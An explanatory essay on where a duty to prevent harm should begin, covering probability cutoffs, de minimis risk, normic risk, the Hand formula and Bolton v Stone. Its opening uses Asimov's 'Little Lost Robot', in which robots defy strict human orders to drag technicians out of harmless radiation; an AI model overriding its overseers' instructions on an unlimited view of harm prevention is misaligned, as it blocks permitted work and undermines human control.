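# Harm thresholds and immediacy: which remote risks create a duty to act

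## Why a duty to prevent harm needs a cutoff

A duty to prevent harm is an obligation to act to protect another person from harm, whether or not one created the danger. Parents have such duties towards their children, employers towards their staff and, under human rights law, states towards people whose lives are under threat. Philosophers disagree about how much strangers owe one another, though few deny that a passer-by should pull a drowning child out of a pond if the only downside is wet clothes.

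The drowning child is an easy case because the harm is almost certain, very serious and about to happen. Most dangers are not like that. A loose paving stone might trip somebody, and a neighbour who does not answer the phone might be lying ill. Nearly everything people do or fail to do carries some chance of harming someone, so a duty to prevent every possible harm would have no end. Anyone who accepts a duty to prevent harm therefore has to say where it stops.

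Harm here means a serious loss to a person, such as death, injury or the destruction of property. Risk is the chance that a harm will occur, judged on the evidence. A duty to act is an obligation to do something to prevent a harm, as distinct from an obligation not to cause one. A threshold, or cutoff, is the level of some quantity, usually probability, above which a duty begins to apply.

### A duty with no threshold

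*I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) contains a well-known fictional example of a duty to act with no threshold. Its robots follow three laws, ranked in strict order. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires obedience to human orders and the Third requires self-preservation, but the First Law overrides both.

In "Little Lost Robot", a story in the book, technicians at a research base sometimes have to enter a field of gamma radiation briefly. The exposure is harmless, but the nearest robot runs in to drag them out. In a weak field the robot succeeds and the work stops, but a slightly stronger field destroys the robot's brain before it reaches the technician. Major-general Kallner, who heads the project, recalls that his staff tried to argue with the robots, which answered that a man who could safely stay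 for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. Strict orders to keep out and the danger to the robots themselves made no difference, because the First Law outranks both obedience and self-preservation. The base had had two radiation accidents since the project began, neither of them fatal.

The robots are right that a man might forget the time. But the First Law applies regardless of how likely he is to forget or what would be lost in rescuing him. In a later scene, a heavy weight falls towards a man in a chair, and a beam of force knocks it aside at the last moment. The experimenters repeat the drop ten times in front of sixty-two ordinary robots and one modified one, and all of them spring forward every time. The company's mathematician remarks that by the third or fourth drop the robots must have known that the man was safe. The ordinary ones still could not help reacting.

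The story is only an illustration and proves nothing about real rules. It also combines two objections, that the risk to the technicians is small and that they have accepted it. These are separate, since consent can make even a large risk a person's own business. The objection about size applies even without consent, because a robot that reasoned the same way beside a busy road would have to stop every pedestrian from crossing.

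The base solves its problem by ordering robots whose First Law lacks the second clause, so it only forbids them to harm a human being. Susan Calvin, the company's robopsychologist, points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man without breaking the law, because it would know it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight had left its hands, gravity would be doing the harm, and the robot could then decide not to catch it. The base has now tried both an unlimited duty to prevent harm and no duty at all, and both fail. A duty that begins at some level of danger lies between them.

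### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The clause the base kept and the clause it cut correspond to two kinds of obligation that philosophers usually separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines an agent-centred constraint as, roughly, a moral reason against a type of action, such as killing or lying, without an equally strong reason to prevent other actions of that type. On this view, one should not kill an innocent person even to stop several other killings. Absolutists hold that at least some constraints may never be broken.

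Much of the philosophical writing on thresholds is about constraints, specifically how likely an act must be to kill someone before it is forbidden. The arguments are useful for a duty to act, but applying them there takes care because risk affects the two obligations differently.

The encyclopedia entry accepts that a person might be certain of violating no constraint by doing nothing, although it considers a demand for such certainty excessive. But doing nothing is the usual way to fail in a duty to prevent harm. A very low threshold for a constraint removes options, while a very low threshold for a duty to act adds tasks that compete for the same time and money. These tasks can lead to paralysis, in which a rule leaves a person with no permissible option or with more duties than anyone could perform.

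The probability thresholds for causing harm may not apply to preventing it either. If the reason to prevent a killing is weaker than the reason not to kill, as the definition of a constraint implies, a probability high enough to forbid an act may be too low to require a rescue. One can believe that a driver must not expose a pedestrian to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death without believing that everyone who could remove a danger of that size must do so.

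### Three places to put the line

The clearest argument that an absolute rule needs a threshold comes from Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Suppose that a moral rule forbids a certain kind of action however much good it would do, and that someone is considering an action which may or may not be of the forbidden kind. Call the probability that it is *p*. Huemer considers three answers that an absolutist could give:

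- The prohibition applies whenever *p* is greater than 0.
- The prohibition applies only when *p* equals 1, that is, when it is certain that the action is of the forbidden kind.
- The prohibition applies when *p* is above some level *t* between 0 and 1. Below *t*, good enough consequences can justify the action.

The first answer forbids far too much. Under an absolute rule against breaking promises, every action would be wrong, because any action has some chance of breaking a promise the agent once made and has since forgotten. A court could never convict anyone under an absolute rule against punishing the innocent, because it is never absolutely certain of a defendant's guilt. The encyclopedia entry gives the more everyday example of driving a friend to the airport, which is plainly permissible even though it carries some risk of killing a pedestrian.

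The second answer instead makes the rule too weak. Almost nothing has a probability of 1, so the rule would almost never apply. A court could punish a defendant it thought very probably innocent if some doubt remained and the benefits were large enough, which is the kind of trade the absolutist wanted to exclude.

These are prohibitions, whereas a duty to prevent harm requires action. Huemer shows that the same difficulty affects positive reasons to bring something about. His example starts from a view suggested by the philosopher Derek Parfit, that the best things in life outweigh any quantity of lesser goods. A donor can give a large sum either to a charity that will certainly improve many lives that are barely worth living, or to an art school, where the money might lead to a masterpiece. If any chance above zero is enough to give the school priority, the donor must choose it. So must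 every other donor, and the search could use up all charitable money, because almost anyone has a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if trained and paid to try. If only certainty is enough, the supreme value of great art never affects a decision, since no gift is certain to produce any.

Huemer's donor is asking what would do the most good, not what he is obliged to do, but the same structure applies to duties. Here a saved life takes the place of the masterpiece, and the duty to save it overrides every lesser good. If the duty applies at any probability above zero, then any precaution with even the slightest chance of saving a life takes priority over everything that merely makes lives better. If it applies only to certain deaths, it requires almost nothing, because preventable deaths are seldom certain beforehand.

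The third answer avoids both extremes, though it has a difficulty when several risks are taken together. Below *t*, a possible harm still counts and can be weighed against other considerations, but it can no longer override them. A de minimis threshold goes further by letting a decision-maker ignore a risk altogether.

Huemer would give up the absolute rule. He proposes that if a harm that is certain to occur provides a reason of some finite weight *W*, then a probability *p* of that harm provides a reason of weight *p* × *W*. A 10% chance gives a tenth of the reason that certainty would give. This removes the fixed line on probability, but a cutoff is still needed because the reason to prevent the harm must be weighed against the burden of acting. As *p* falls, the reason eventually stops outweighing that burden, and below that point there is no duty to act. Because the cutoff now results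 from this weighing, its position varies from case to case, and the argument for having one does not depend on absolutism.

### Nozick's question

If there has to be a cutoff, someone has to say where it goes and why. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) raised this as a problem for theories of natural rights, which people have before any government grants them. If a harm would violate someone's rights, he asked, "how slight a probability" of that harm also violates them?

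Mining and running trains may expose a passer-by to as much danger as being forced to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough chambers. Society prohibits the game but permits mining and trains because it considers them valuable enough. The size of a risk alone therefore does not explain what people allow.

Nozick then suggested that the probability cutoff might be lower for more severe harms, since a single cutoff for all harms seems too crude. This could be done with expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by a measure of its size. An action would violate a person's rights when its expected harm to him reached a specified value. A natural candidate for that value is the smallest harm that violates someone's rights when it is certain to happen. Nozick observed that the natural-rights tradition cannot use this candidate, because it holds that stealing even a penny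 or a pin is a violation and so recognises no minimum. Even if the minimum were a penny, and a death counted as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death would reach the threshold, which brings back most of the trouble with a threshold of zero.

Nozick found it difficult to imagine any "principled way" for the tradition to draw the line. In a footnote he suggested that the question itself may be at fault. Probability varies continuously, so if one considers only probability, any cutoff other than 0 or 1 will appear arbitrary. Huemer's argument makes this worse because it rules out 0 and 1. The encyclopedia entry illustrates the same worry with the question of why the maximum acceptable risk should be 0.1% and not 0.2% or 0.01%.

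The footnote also contains the most promising reply. Nozick thought that a theory might start from considerations "perpendicular" to probability, meaning other features of the situation. These might justify drawing the line at a particular probability for reasons unrelated to the probability scale. Or the theory might have no single line, and forbid one act while allowing another with a higher expected harm. He added that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of either type.

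The legal scholar Charles Fried proposed that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because each would gain the freedom to pursue his own ends in exchange. Nozick worried that this bargain is unfair to some people, such as children who die of these risks before they can enjoy that freedom. People might make a similar bargain about prevention, giving up the claim that others should guard them against every remote danger in return for not having to guard everyone else. This is a good reason to have a threshold, but the word "normal" doesn't specify where it should be.

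The problem remained more than forty years later, when Holm (2016) concluded in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* that a right against being exposed to risk seems doomed unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. Both works concern people who impose risks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, Nozick's rights limit what others may do to a person. They do not by themselves oblige anyone to come to his aid, so a theory of the duty to act has to establish that obligation separately.

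### The cracked walkway

An example shows what such a theory would have to settle. A caretaker notices a crack in an outside walkway that a building's residents must use. The owner will demolish the building in a year, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the walkway will collapse and kill someone before then. If one death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected harm is $10,000. Only a repair will remove the risk, and it costs $8,000 whenever the caretaker has it done.

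If any probability of harm above zero creates a duty to act, the caretaker must have the walkway repaired. He must also deal with every worn stair and wet leaf, and he would have to repair the walkway even if the work cost $8 million and the chance of a collapse were one in a billion. If only certain harm creates a duty, he may leave the crack alone. If the duty begins at a threshold between these extremes, the answer depends on where the threshold is set. The caretaker faces a 0.1% risk, so he must act if the threshold is 0.01% but not if it is 0.2%, and a threshold of 0.1% falls exactly on his risk. Probability alone gives him no reason to prefer one of these thresholds to another.

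A complete rule would therefore have to tell the caretaker more than a number. It would have to state:

- how probable a harm must be, and over what period, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 in a year is far smaller on any one day
- how grave the harm must be, and how much he has to spend to prevent it
- whether he should judge the crack by itself or together with the other small risks in the building
- whether it matters how soon the collapse would come, as distinct from how soon the last chance to prevent it will pass
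- what he must know about the crack, and whether he is at fault if he never looked
- how many further steps, accidents and choices by other people may lie between his failure to act and a death
- what he should do when he has several such duties and cannot carry out all of them.

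## Risks too small to count

The caretaker might answer that a 1-in-1,000 risk is too small to think about. People often reason this way. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) gives the example of a cook who is missing an ingredient and wonders whether to drive to the local shops. He considers the time, the effort and whether the shops are open, but not the chance that he will kill someone on the way. The de minimis principle turns this habit into a rule by allowing decision-makers to ignore any harm whose probability is below a certain level. Nobody would then have to take even a free precaution against such a harm. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles".

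### From a coin game to cancer regulation

The idea is about three centuries old and began with a gambling puzzle, the St. Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. He wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected value (a half chance of $2, a quarter chance of $4), and there is no limit to the length, so the expected value is infinite. A player who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price to play, even though he would win $4 or less in three games out of four.

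Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, traces one solution back to a 1714 letter in which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The French naturalist Buffon took up the idea in a 1777 essay, and later writers usually credit him with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. With that cutoff, a player ignores any game of fourteen tosses or more, because the chance that the first head comes on the fourteenth toss is 1 in 16,384. Thirteen possible lengths remain, so the game is worth about $13.

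Regulators use similar cutoffs. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, counts a procedure as a de minimis test if the decision-maker has to determine whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, and the answer makes some difference to the choice. He collected these examples from the United States:

| Regulator and subject | Cutoff | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency, air pollution | lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million to the most exposed person | whether to consider stricter emission limits |
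| Environmental Protection Agency, inactive waste sites | lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million | whether a site needs a clean-up |
| Food and Drug Administration, some food additives | lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million to a heavy consumer | whether to license the additive |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration, workplace carcinogens | cancer risk well below 1 in 1,000 from a working life of exposure | whether to leave the substance unregulated |
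| Army Corps of Engineers, many levees | a flood with a 1-in-100 chance each year | how high to build |

The flood in the last row is the "hundred-year flood". Engineers design the levee to hold it and ignore anything larger. The 1% chance of a larger flood looks small only because it covers a single year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one is about 26%.

The cancer figures instead measure the extra risk that one source adds for one person. In Adler's example, Jim has a 1% chance of cancer if he avoids a toxin and a 1.01% chance if he is exposed to it, so the toxin adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. This added risk is more useful for deciding whether someone has a duty to act, because it is the amount they could remove by acting.

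It is still unclear which cutoff the caretaker should use. If a hundred residents share the 1-in-1,000 risk equally, each faces a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the environmental cutoff but far below the workplace one. Some writers want a single cutoff for every context, and others would base the cutoff on comparable risks that people already run in daily life. Smith reports the objection that this second method is also arbitrary, because background risks vary by time and place and people do not always ignore them.

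### Too improbable, or too costly to think about

A person may ignore a risk because it is improbable or because thinking about it would take too much effort. These reasons are easy to confuse, since improbable risks are often the least worth studying. Someone who could work out every probability instantly and effortlessly would no longer have the second reason, but would still have the first if improbability is itself a reason to ignore a risk.

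Adler thinks only the effort that analysis takes could justify a cutoff. Real decision-makers cannot consider everything. For example, infinitely many curves might relate the dose of a chemical to the harm it does, and an analyst has to set most of them aside. A quick screening test also saves work if the test and a short analysis together take less effort than a full analysis.

But saving work is not enough to justify a method. A regulator who ignored every cancer risk below 1 in 10 would save a lot of work too. Regulators need a way to tell good shortcuts from bad ones, and Adler argues that nobody has found one. Fully calculating whether a shortcut is worth taking would require knowing what the longer method would have recommended, which means doing the calculation the shortcut was meant to avoid.

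The caretaker need not test every paving stone with instruments, because of the effort of thinking about every risk. That effort does little to excuse him for ignoring the crack, since he already knows that the risk is 1 in 1,000 and that the repair costs $8,000, and so has done most of the thinking. If he may still ignore the crack, it must be because the harm is unlikely.

### Arguments for ignoring the improbable

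Absolutists especially need a cutoff below which risks don't count. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses the view that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. One way to express this is to treat a death as infinitely bad. Suppose a doctor can choose among three drugs that will each cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a chance of 1 in 100 million. Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, so on this theory all three drugs are equally bad, which is absurd.

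The absolutist can avoid this by comparing options on lives first and considering headaches only to break ties. The doctor must then choose the third drug. But this rule also makes it wrong to drive to a pharmacy for a friend's painkillers if the trip has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing someone. With a cutoff of 1 in 50 million, the drive is permissible, and the absolutist can still refuse to trade a certain death for any number of headaches. Smith thinks that even a perfect reasoner would need the cutoff, because anyone who treats the drive as a matter of life and death can't give any weight to the friend's headache.

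The other argument does not depend on absolutism. A stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war that would kill several billion people if the man refuses. The man does not believe him, but cannot rule it out completely. If the probability is one in a billion, the expected loss from refusing is several lives, which is worse than losing a wallet. Lowering the probability does not help, because the stranger can describe a worse catastrophe. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous harm decide the matter. Without some protection against fanaticism, anyone could place other people under a duty to act by inventing a large enough disaster.

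The second argument should worry more people than the first, because the threat is a problem for anyone who multiplies probabilities by harms. Huemer responded to the absolutist's difficulty by giving up absolute rules, and someone who agrees with him doesn't need a cutoff to save those rules. Still, Smith describes both problems as far from decisive against ordinary expected value.

### Why an ideal reasoner would not need a cutoff

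Adler examines whether any major moral theory would recommend a de minimis test to somebody who was perfectly rational and perfectly conscientious. He starts with consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes. If *p* is the probability that a harm occurs, the value of an option is:

*p* × (value if the harm occurs) + (1 − *p*) × (value if it does not)

As *p* falls, the harm matters less and less, but it never suddenly stops mattering. Rounding small probabilities down to zero might usually give nearly the same answer, but a reasoner who can calculate without effort has no reason to settle for an approximation. This is a strong argument for those who accept the formula, though the stranger's threat is a reason to doubt that the formula gives the right answer when probabilities are minute.

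A cutoff seems easier to defend in theories based on rights, on the grounds that a tiny risk wrongs nobody, but Adler offers a counterexample. Someone plays Russian roulette on another person with a bomb that has a 1-in-10-million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the victim has surely been wronged. A cutoff also would not reliably permit everyday activities. Adler puts the chance that his own driving will kill a pedestrian at 1 in a million or more, so a cutoff at that level would not excuse him.

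He also considers a chemical that kills only people with a very rare mutation. One form greatly improves their health before they die, and another does them no good. Under a probability cutoff, a polluter is excused for releasing either form. Someone who believes in rights should at least object to the useless one. This suggests that a small risk is excused by the benefit that comes with it.

Theories based on a hypothetical contract fare no better. If the parties maximise their own expected welfare, they will use the formula above. If they guard against the worst case, they must consider every outcome with any chance of happening. Adler leaves open what the parties would choose if they were altruistic or were choosing general rules.

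His alternative is to compare the risk with the benefit. Suppose a polluting process saves $70 million a year and is expected to kill ten people, and each death counts as a loss of $6 million. The benefit is only slightly larger than the harm, and most believers in rights would consider that far too little to justify killing. If the expected deaths fall to a hundredth and the savings stay the same, the process may become acceptable. If the savings also fall to a hundredth, it becomes wrong again, although the risk to each person is now no more than 1 in a million. The same reasoning applies to preventing harm. Someone who can remove a 1-in-a-million risk without giving anything up has no good reason to leave it in place.

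### How to make a risk disappear

A probability cutoff has a further defect, which does not depend on any moral theory. The same danger can fall above or below the cutoff, depending on how it is divided into risks. Suppose that twenty brackets hold up the cracked walkway, and that each has a 1-in-20,000 chance of being the one that starts a fatal collapse. The total is 20 × 1/20,000, or 1 in 1,000, as before. If the cutoff is 1 in 10,000 and the caretaker treats the collapse as one risk, he must consider it, because it is ten times the cutoff. If he treats it as twenty risks, he may ignore them all, because each is half the cutoff.

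This is the partition problem, and it was present even in the coin game. Games of fourteen tosses or more have a combined probability of 1 in 8,192, which is above the cutoff that was supposed to exclude them. In Smith's own example, a householder wants to drill into a wall that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos. Any asbestos is equally likely to be blue or brown, so the chance of each type is 1 in 20,000. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, he must consider the risk of asbestos but may ignore both the risk of blue asbestos and the risk of brown asbestos.

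Barrington answers the objection that one of the descriptions is artificial with a case in which both are correct. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building containing 100 civilians. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit either of two buildings, one containing 99 civilians and the other 101. If outcomes with a probability below 0.3% are ignored, Boris may not test his missile but Doris may, because her risk divides into two outcomes of 0.2% each.

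Several repairs are available, but most of them fail:

- **Always use the most detailed description.** Smith points out that drilling into a wall could release millions of slightly different mixtures of dust. In enough detail, every outcome falls below the cutoff, including the harmless ones, and there is nothing left on which to base a decision.
- **Compare each outcome with the most probable one.** If the safe outcome has a probability of 99.8% and the harmful one 0.2%, the harm looks negligible. But if the safe outcome divides into two equally likely versions, the harm becomes twice as large by comparison. Barrington objects that harmless details could then make a permissible act forbidden.
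- **Lower the cutoff as the description becomes more detailed.** Barrington imagines a third commander, Morris, whose missile is just safe enough to test. He then learns that a successful test will also win him one of many prizes. The cutoff has to fall to keep all the prizes in view, and this brings the risk of an accident back into view as well. Morris may test the missile without the prizes but not with them.
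- **Add together all the ways in which the same harm could happen.** This is the most sensible repair. The caretaker should ask how likely it is that the walkway will kill someone, whichever bracket fails first, and the answer is 1 in 1,000.

Even with the last repair, he must still decide what to include in the same total, for instance whether to count the worn stairs. The repair also doesn't solve some other problems that Barrington raises. In one, a clinician may ignore any risk below 1 in 500,000. She has a vaccine with a 1-in-100-million chance of killing the patient, and for fun she has mixed a chemical into one dose that turns it pink and makes it a hundred times more dangerous. Both risks are below her cutoff, so under this rule she has no reason to prefer the safer dose.

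She could move the cutoff to a point between the two risks. But if an even safer third vaccine arrives, the cutoff must move again, and the original vaccine's risk will then be above it. Giving the original vaccine would go from being better than giving none to being worse, although neither option has changed.

If people ignore a risk because its probability is below a cutoff, the size of the harm no longer matters. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below the cutoff, a driver has no reason to avoid a car that would set off the world's nuclear weapons in a collision. People would also ignore improbable gains, however large. In Barrington's final case, a man may ignore the 1-in-365 chance that his housemate is at home tonight. A billionaire friend offers him a bet that pays $1 billion if the housemate is in and loses him a penny if the housemate is out. Because the man has rounded the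 chance down to zero, he treats the bet as a certain loss of a penny.

Barrington therefore proposes using a probability threshold to rule out actions rather than to ignore risks. An agent should first rule out any action that is too likely to violate a duty, and then choose among the remaining actions by expected value, with small risks included. Under this rule, the clinician would have to use the safer vaccine.

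### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) conclude that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include a de minimis threshold. Either applying the threshold means ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as the certain death of a person, or ordinary people with limited time and information cannot apply it.

A cutoff on small probabilities can exclude even a certain death. Suppose a man has swallowed poison and is sure to die within a day, with every moment equally likely. A day has 86,400 seconds, so his chance of dying in any particular second is well below 1 in 10,000. Someone who applied a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 to each second separately would ignore his death entirely.

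The obvious remedy is to add the seconds together, just as the caretaker should add the brackets together, but this leads to the other half of the dilemma. If people must add up every way a harm could occur before they ignore any of them, they must first identify the possibilities and estimate how likely each one is. That takes time and information they may not have, and it removes much of the saving in effort, which on Adler's view was the only benefit of a cutoff.

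Anyone who treats the cutoff as a basic principle will find the first half of the dilemma hard to escape. The second half is weaker, because people can often estimate a total risk without listing its parts. An engineer, for example, could give the caretaker one figure for the whole walkway. So the principle may still work as a rule of thumb that people drop when somebody points out a risk it missed.

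### Abnormal instead of improbable

Smith agrees that people may ignore some risks, but he replaces the test. He considers a risk negligible if the event would be sufficiently abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. For example, a twenty-minute bus ride that takes an hour needs an explanation, such as a breakdown or a blocked road, while an opponent's excellent poker hand needs none beyond luck. He calls this kind of risk normic risk.

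An abnormal outcome can be more probable than a normal one. Suppose a ticket is drawn from a barrel containing one marked ticket and a great many blanks, and an innocent person dies if the marked one is drawn. With enough blanks, the chance of death falls below any cutoff on probability. But some ticket has to be drawn, and drawing the marked one would need no more explanation than drawing any other, so on Smith's account this risk is never negligible. A fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy may be more probable than a death in the lottery, but it would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, so the driver may ignore the risk.

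This also deals with the partition problem. Smith gives each possibility a degree of abnormality, starting from 0 for the most normal. To explain why "A or B" happened, it is enough to explain either A or B, so the combination is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two:

ab(A or B) = the smaller of ab(A) and ab(B)

If a whole risk is normal enough to count, at least one of its parts must be too, so we can no longer dismiss the risk of collapse by considering the twenty brackets separately.

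In Smith's theory, probability still determines how much weight each remaining outcome gets. Smith permits people to ignore abnormal risks but does not require them to. They may use ordinary expected value instead, so an action is required only if both methods select it. If an inspector had just passed the walkway as sound, a collapse would be abnormal, and the caretaker could leave the walkway alone. Once the caretaker has seen the crack, a collapse would be easy to explain, so he must count the risk. On the earlier figures, the repair is worth its cost.

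### Rights against risk

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, answers a version of Nozick's question about which risks violate a person's rights. If people had a right against every risk, a man would violate his neighbour's rights by making toast, since toasters occasionally start fatal fires. If they had a right only against risks above 1 in 500,000, he could pick at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, and fire it at his neighbour's head, because the chance of death would be 1 in 600,000. Smith proposes that people have a right against high normic risk, which is the risk of a harm that would need little special explanation if it happened. Firing the revolver violates this right because a death from it would need no special explanation, whereas a death from the toaster would.

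He tentatively connects this with responsibility. If the toast leads to a death, faulty wiring or a gas leak will be partly to blame, whereas the man who fired the gun is fully responsible if it goes off.

In a harder case, a man can dump toxic waste in a pond, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of harming his one neighbour, or in a river, with a 1-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the downstream risks are independent, the chance that at least one person will be harmed is about 63%. A cutoff between the two individual risks would still favour the river. Smith's account gives a better answer if the amount of poison that reaches each person is a matter of luck, because dumping in the river then violates a million people's rights.

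But if fences and penalties normally kept everyone away from the water, any injury would need a special explanation, and dumping in the river might violate nobody's rights, even if the chance of an injury were still 63%. Smith accepts this, and thinks that anyone who still considers the river worse should look for a reason other than individual rights. Whatever its merits as a theory of rights, this test would be dangerous as the only condition on a duty to act, because it would let officials downstream ignore an injury they knew was more likely than not.

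Smith acknowledges a similar difficulty. In one example, twenty supports hold up a roof damaged by an earthquake, and the roof will fall if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so a failure would be abnormal. The rule for combinations implies that the roof's fall would be equally abnormal, however many supports there were. Yet if each support had an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof would have an 18% chance of falling, which anyone planning to move in should consider. Smith leaves the problem open, and observes that a probability cutoff has the same problem if one can assess each support's risk separately.

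In his paper on rights, he mentions recognising a right against high risk of either kind as a possible solution. For a duty to act, this would mean that a risk is negligible only if it is both abnormal and improbable. It would cover the roof, as long as the probability used is a person's total chance of being hurt, from all the supports together.

### The exchange over abnormality

Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* replies to three objections that Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised to his account. The first applies to any de minimis principle. Suppose that two repairs to the walkway cost the same and work equally well, except that one leaves a small, abnormal risk of collapse. Anyone who ignores that risk must regard the repairs as equally good, although the safer one is plainly better. Smith says he could accept this result, but he also suggests using ordinary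 expected value to break the tie when two options are equally good once abnormal risks are set aside. This works only for exact ties, so if the safer repair costs a dollar more, the caretaker may still choose the riskier one.

Another objection is that the most extreme dangers are often the most abnormal. Building materials usually release very little radon, a radioactive gas, so a dangerously high level would be unusual, but ignoring it for that reason seems wrong. Smith answers that whether a danger is abnormal depends on the evidence. A high level would not need explaining just because average levels are known to be low. It would need explaining if the materials had passed a thorough test, and then it might be reasonable to ignore the possibility. He adds that people should sometimes ignore even extreme dangers. A shopper choosing between two supermarkets need not consider that one route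 passes some embassies, where a collision might injure a diplomat and indirectly cause a nuclear war.

The remaining objection concerns illnesses that are abnormal but cheap to treat, such as diabetes and an underactive thyroid. Smith again appeals to the evidence, since a patient's symptoms can make an illness the normal explanation. But some illnesses have no early symptoms. Smith considers a traveller who feels well, knows of no tick bite and wonders whether Lyme disease will spoil a trip in two weeks. It seems reasonable for the traveller to book the trip without worrying about the disease. It is less clear that a doctor may ignore a serious disease that a cheap and harmless test would detect. Smith's criterion depends only on how much explanation the disease would need, so the cost of detecting it makes no difference to whether the doctor may ignore it.

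## How severity and the cost of acting move the threshold

Unlike Smith, judges in negligence cases, which concern harm done through carelessness, treat the burden of preventing a harm as central. They expect more of people when the harm would be grave or the burden small, so a lower probability of harm is enough to create a duty in those cases.

### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of this idea is by Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, an American appeal ruling about a sunken barge. In January 1944, two men from a tug checked the lines holding a row of six barges to a New York pier. The lines gave way soon afterwards, and wind and tide carried the barges onto a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Its caretaker had left twenty-one hours before the barges broke away. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew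 it was leaking, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

The men from the tug were at fault for the barges going adrift. The court also had to decide whether the owner of the *Anna C* was at fault for having nobody aboard, so this part of the case concerned a failure to prevent harm. Hand found no general rule in earlier decisions about absent bargees. He proposed that the owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if:

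*B* < *P* × *L*

A storm or a crowded harbour raises *P*. The burden of keeping a bargee aboard also counts, because he has to go ashore sometimes, and Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court held that, in a harbour full of wartime traffic, the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand put no figures into his formula and used it only to organise the court's judgement.

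Dividing both sides by *L* turns the formula into a threshold. There is a duty to take the precaution when *P* is greater than *B*/*L*. For the cracked walkway, *B* is the $8,000 repair and *L* is a death counted as $10 million, so the threshold is 8,000/10,000,000, or 1 in 1,250. The caretaker's risk is 1 in 1,000, which is higher, so he must have the walkway repaired. Changing either figure moves the threshold:

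| Precaution and its cost | Harm it would prevent | Probability above which he must act |
|---|---|---|
| repair, $8,000 | one death, $10 million | 1 in 1,250 |
| repair, $8,000 | five deaths, $50 million | 1 in 6,250 |
| repair, $8,000 | a broken leg, $100,000 | 8 in 100 |
| repair, $12,000 | one death, $10 million | about 1 in 833 |
| rope around the worst part, $50 | one death, $10 million | 1 in 200,000 |

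These figures assume that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it removes only part, *P* must be the amount by which it lowers the probability. Suppose a $500 prop would halve the chance of a collapse. It would remove $5,000 of expected harm, so the caretaker must install it. He would have to pay for the full $8,000 repair if the only alternative were doing nothing, but with the prop in place the repair would remove only the remaining $5,000 of expected harm, so he would no longer have to pay for it.

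The formula partly fulfills Nozick's hope that something other than probability might fix the cutoff, because it derives the threshold of 1 in 1,250 from a repair bill and the value of a life. But someone still has to choose the value of a life. If a death counts as $6 million, the figure in Adler's pollution example, the threshold rises to 1 in 750 and the caretaker may leave the crack alone.

### Six cricket balls

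The leading English case on small risks is *Bolton v Stone*, decided by the House of Lords in 1951. In August 1947, Bessie Stone was standing in the road outside her house when a batsman at the neighbouring cricket ground hit a ball over the fence and injured her. The 7-foot fence stood on rising ground, so its top was about 17 feet above the pitch. It was 78 yards from the batsman, and the ball struck Miss Stone just under 100 yards from him. She sued the committee and members of the club.

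The club had played there since about 1864, and the road dated from 1910. Two people who had been members for more than thirty years called the hit altogether exceptional. A man whose house was nearer the ground recalled balls reaching his house or yard five or six times in the last few years, though his evidence was vague. Lord Porter thought the evidence proved that six balls had been hit into the road in 38 years. Lord Reid (1966), who had also sat on the earlier case, put it at about six in 28 years in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*. On either count, a ball reached the road roughly once every five or six years.

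Miss Stone argued that even one ball in the road should have warned the club that somebody might get hurt. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for the club. Lord Porter accepted that the club knew a ball might be hit out of the ground and conceivably hit someone. But he reasoned that if this were enough to make the club liable, nobody could safely fly an aeroplane or drive a car. An injury had to be probable enough for a reasonable man to anticipate it.

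The chance of an injury was far smaller than the chance of a ball in the road, because few people used the road. According to Reid, a mathematician could have worked out that such an accident was likely only once in "so many thousand years". Suppose a ball reached the road every five years and had a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting anyone, which would mean one injury in 5,000 years. If an injury counts as a $100,000 loss, the expected harm is $20 a year, and under Hand's formula the club need not pay for a higher fence that costs more than $20 a year.

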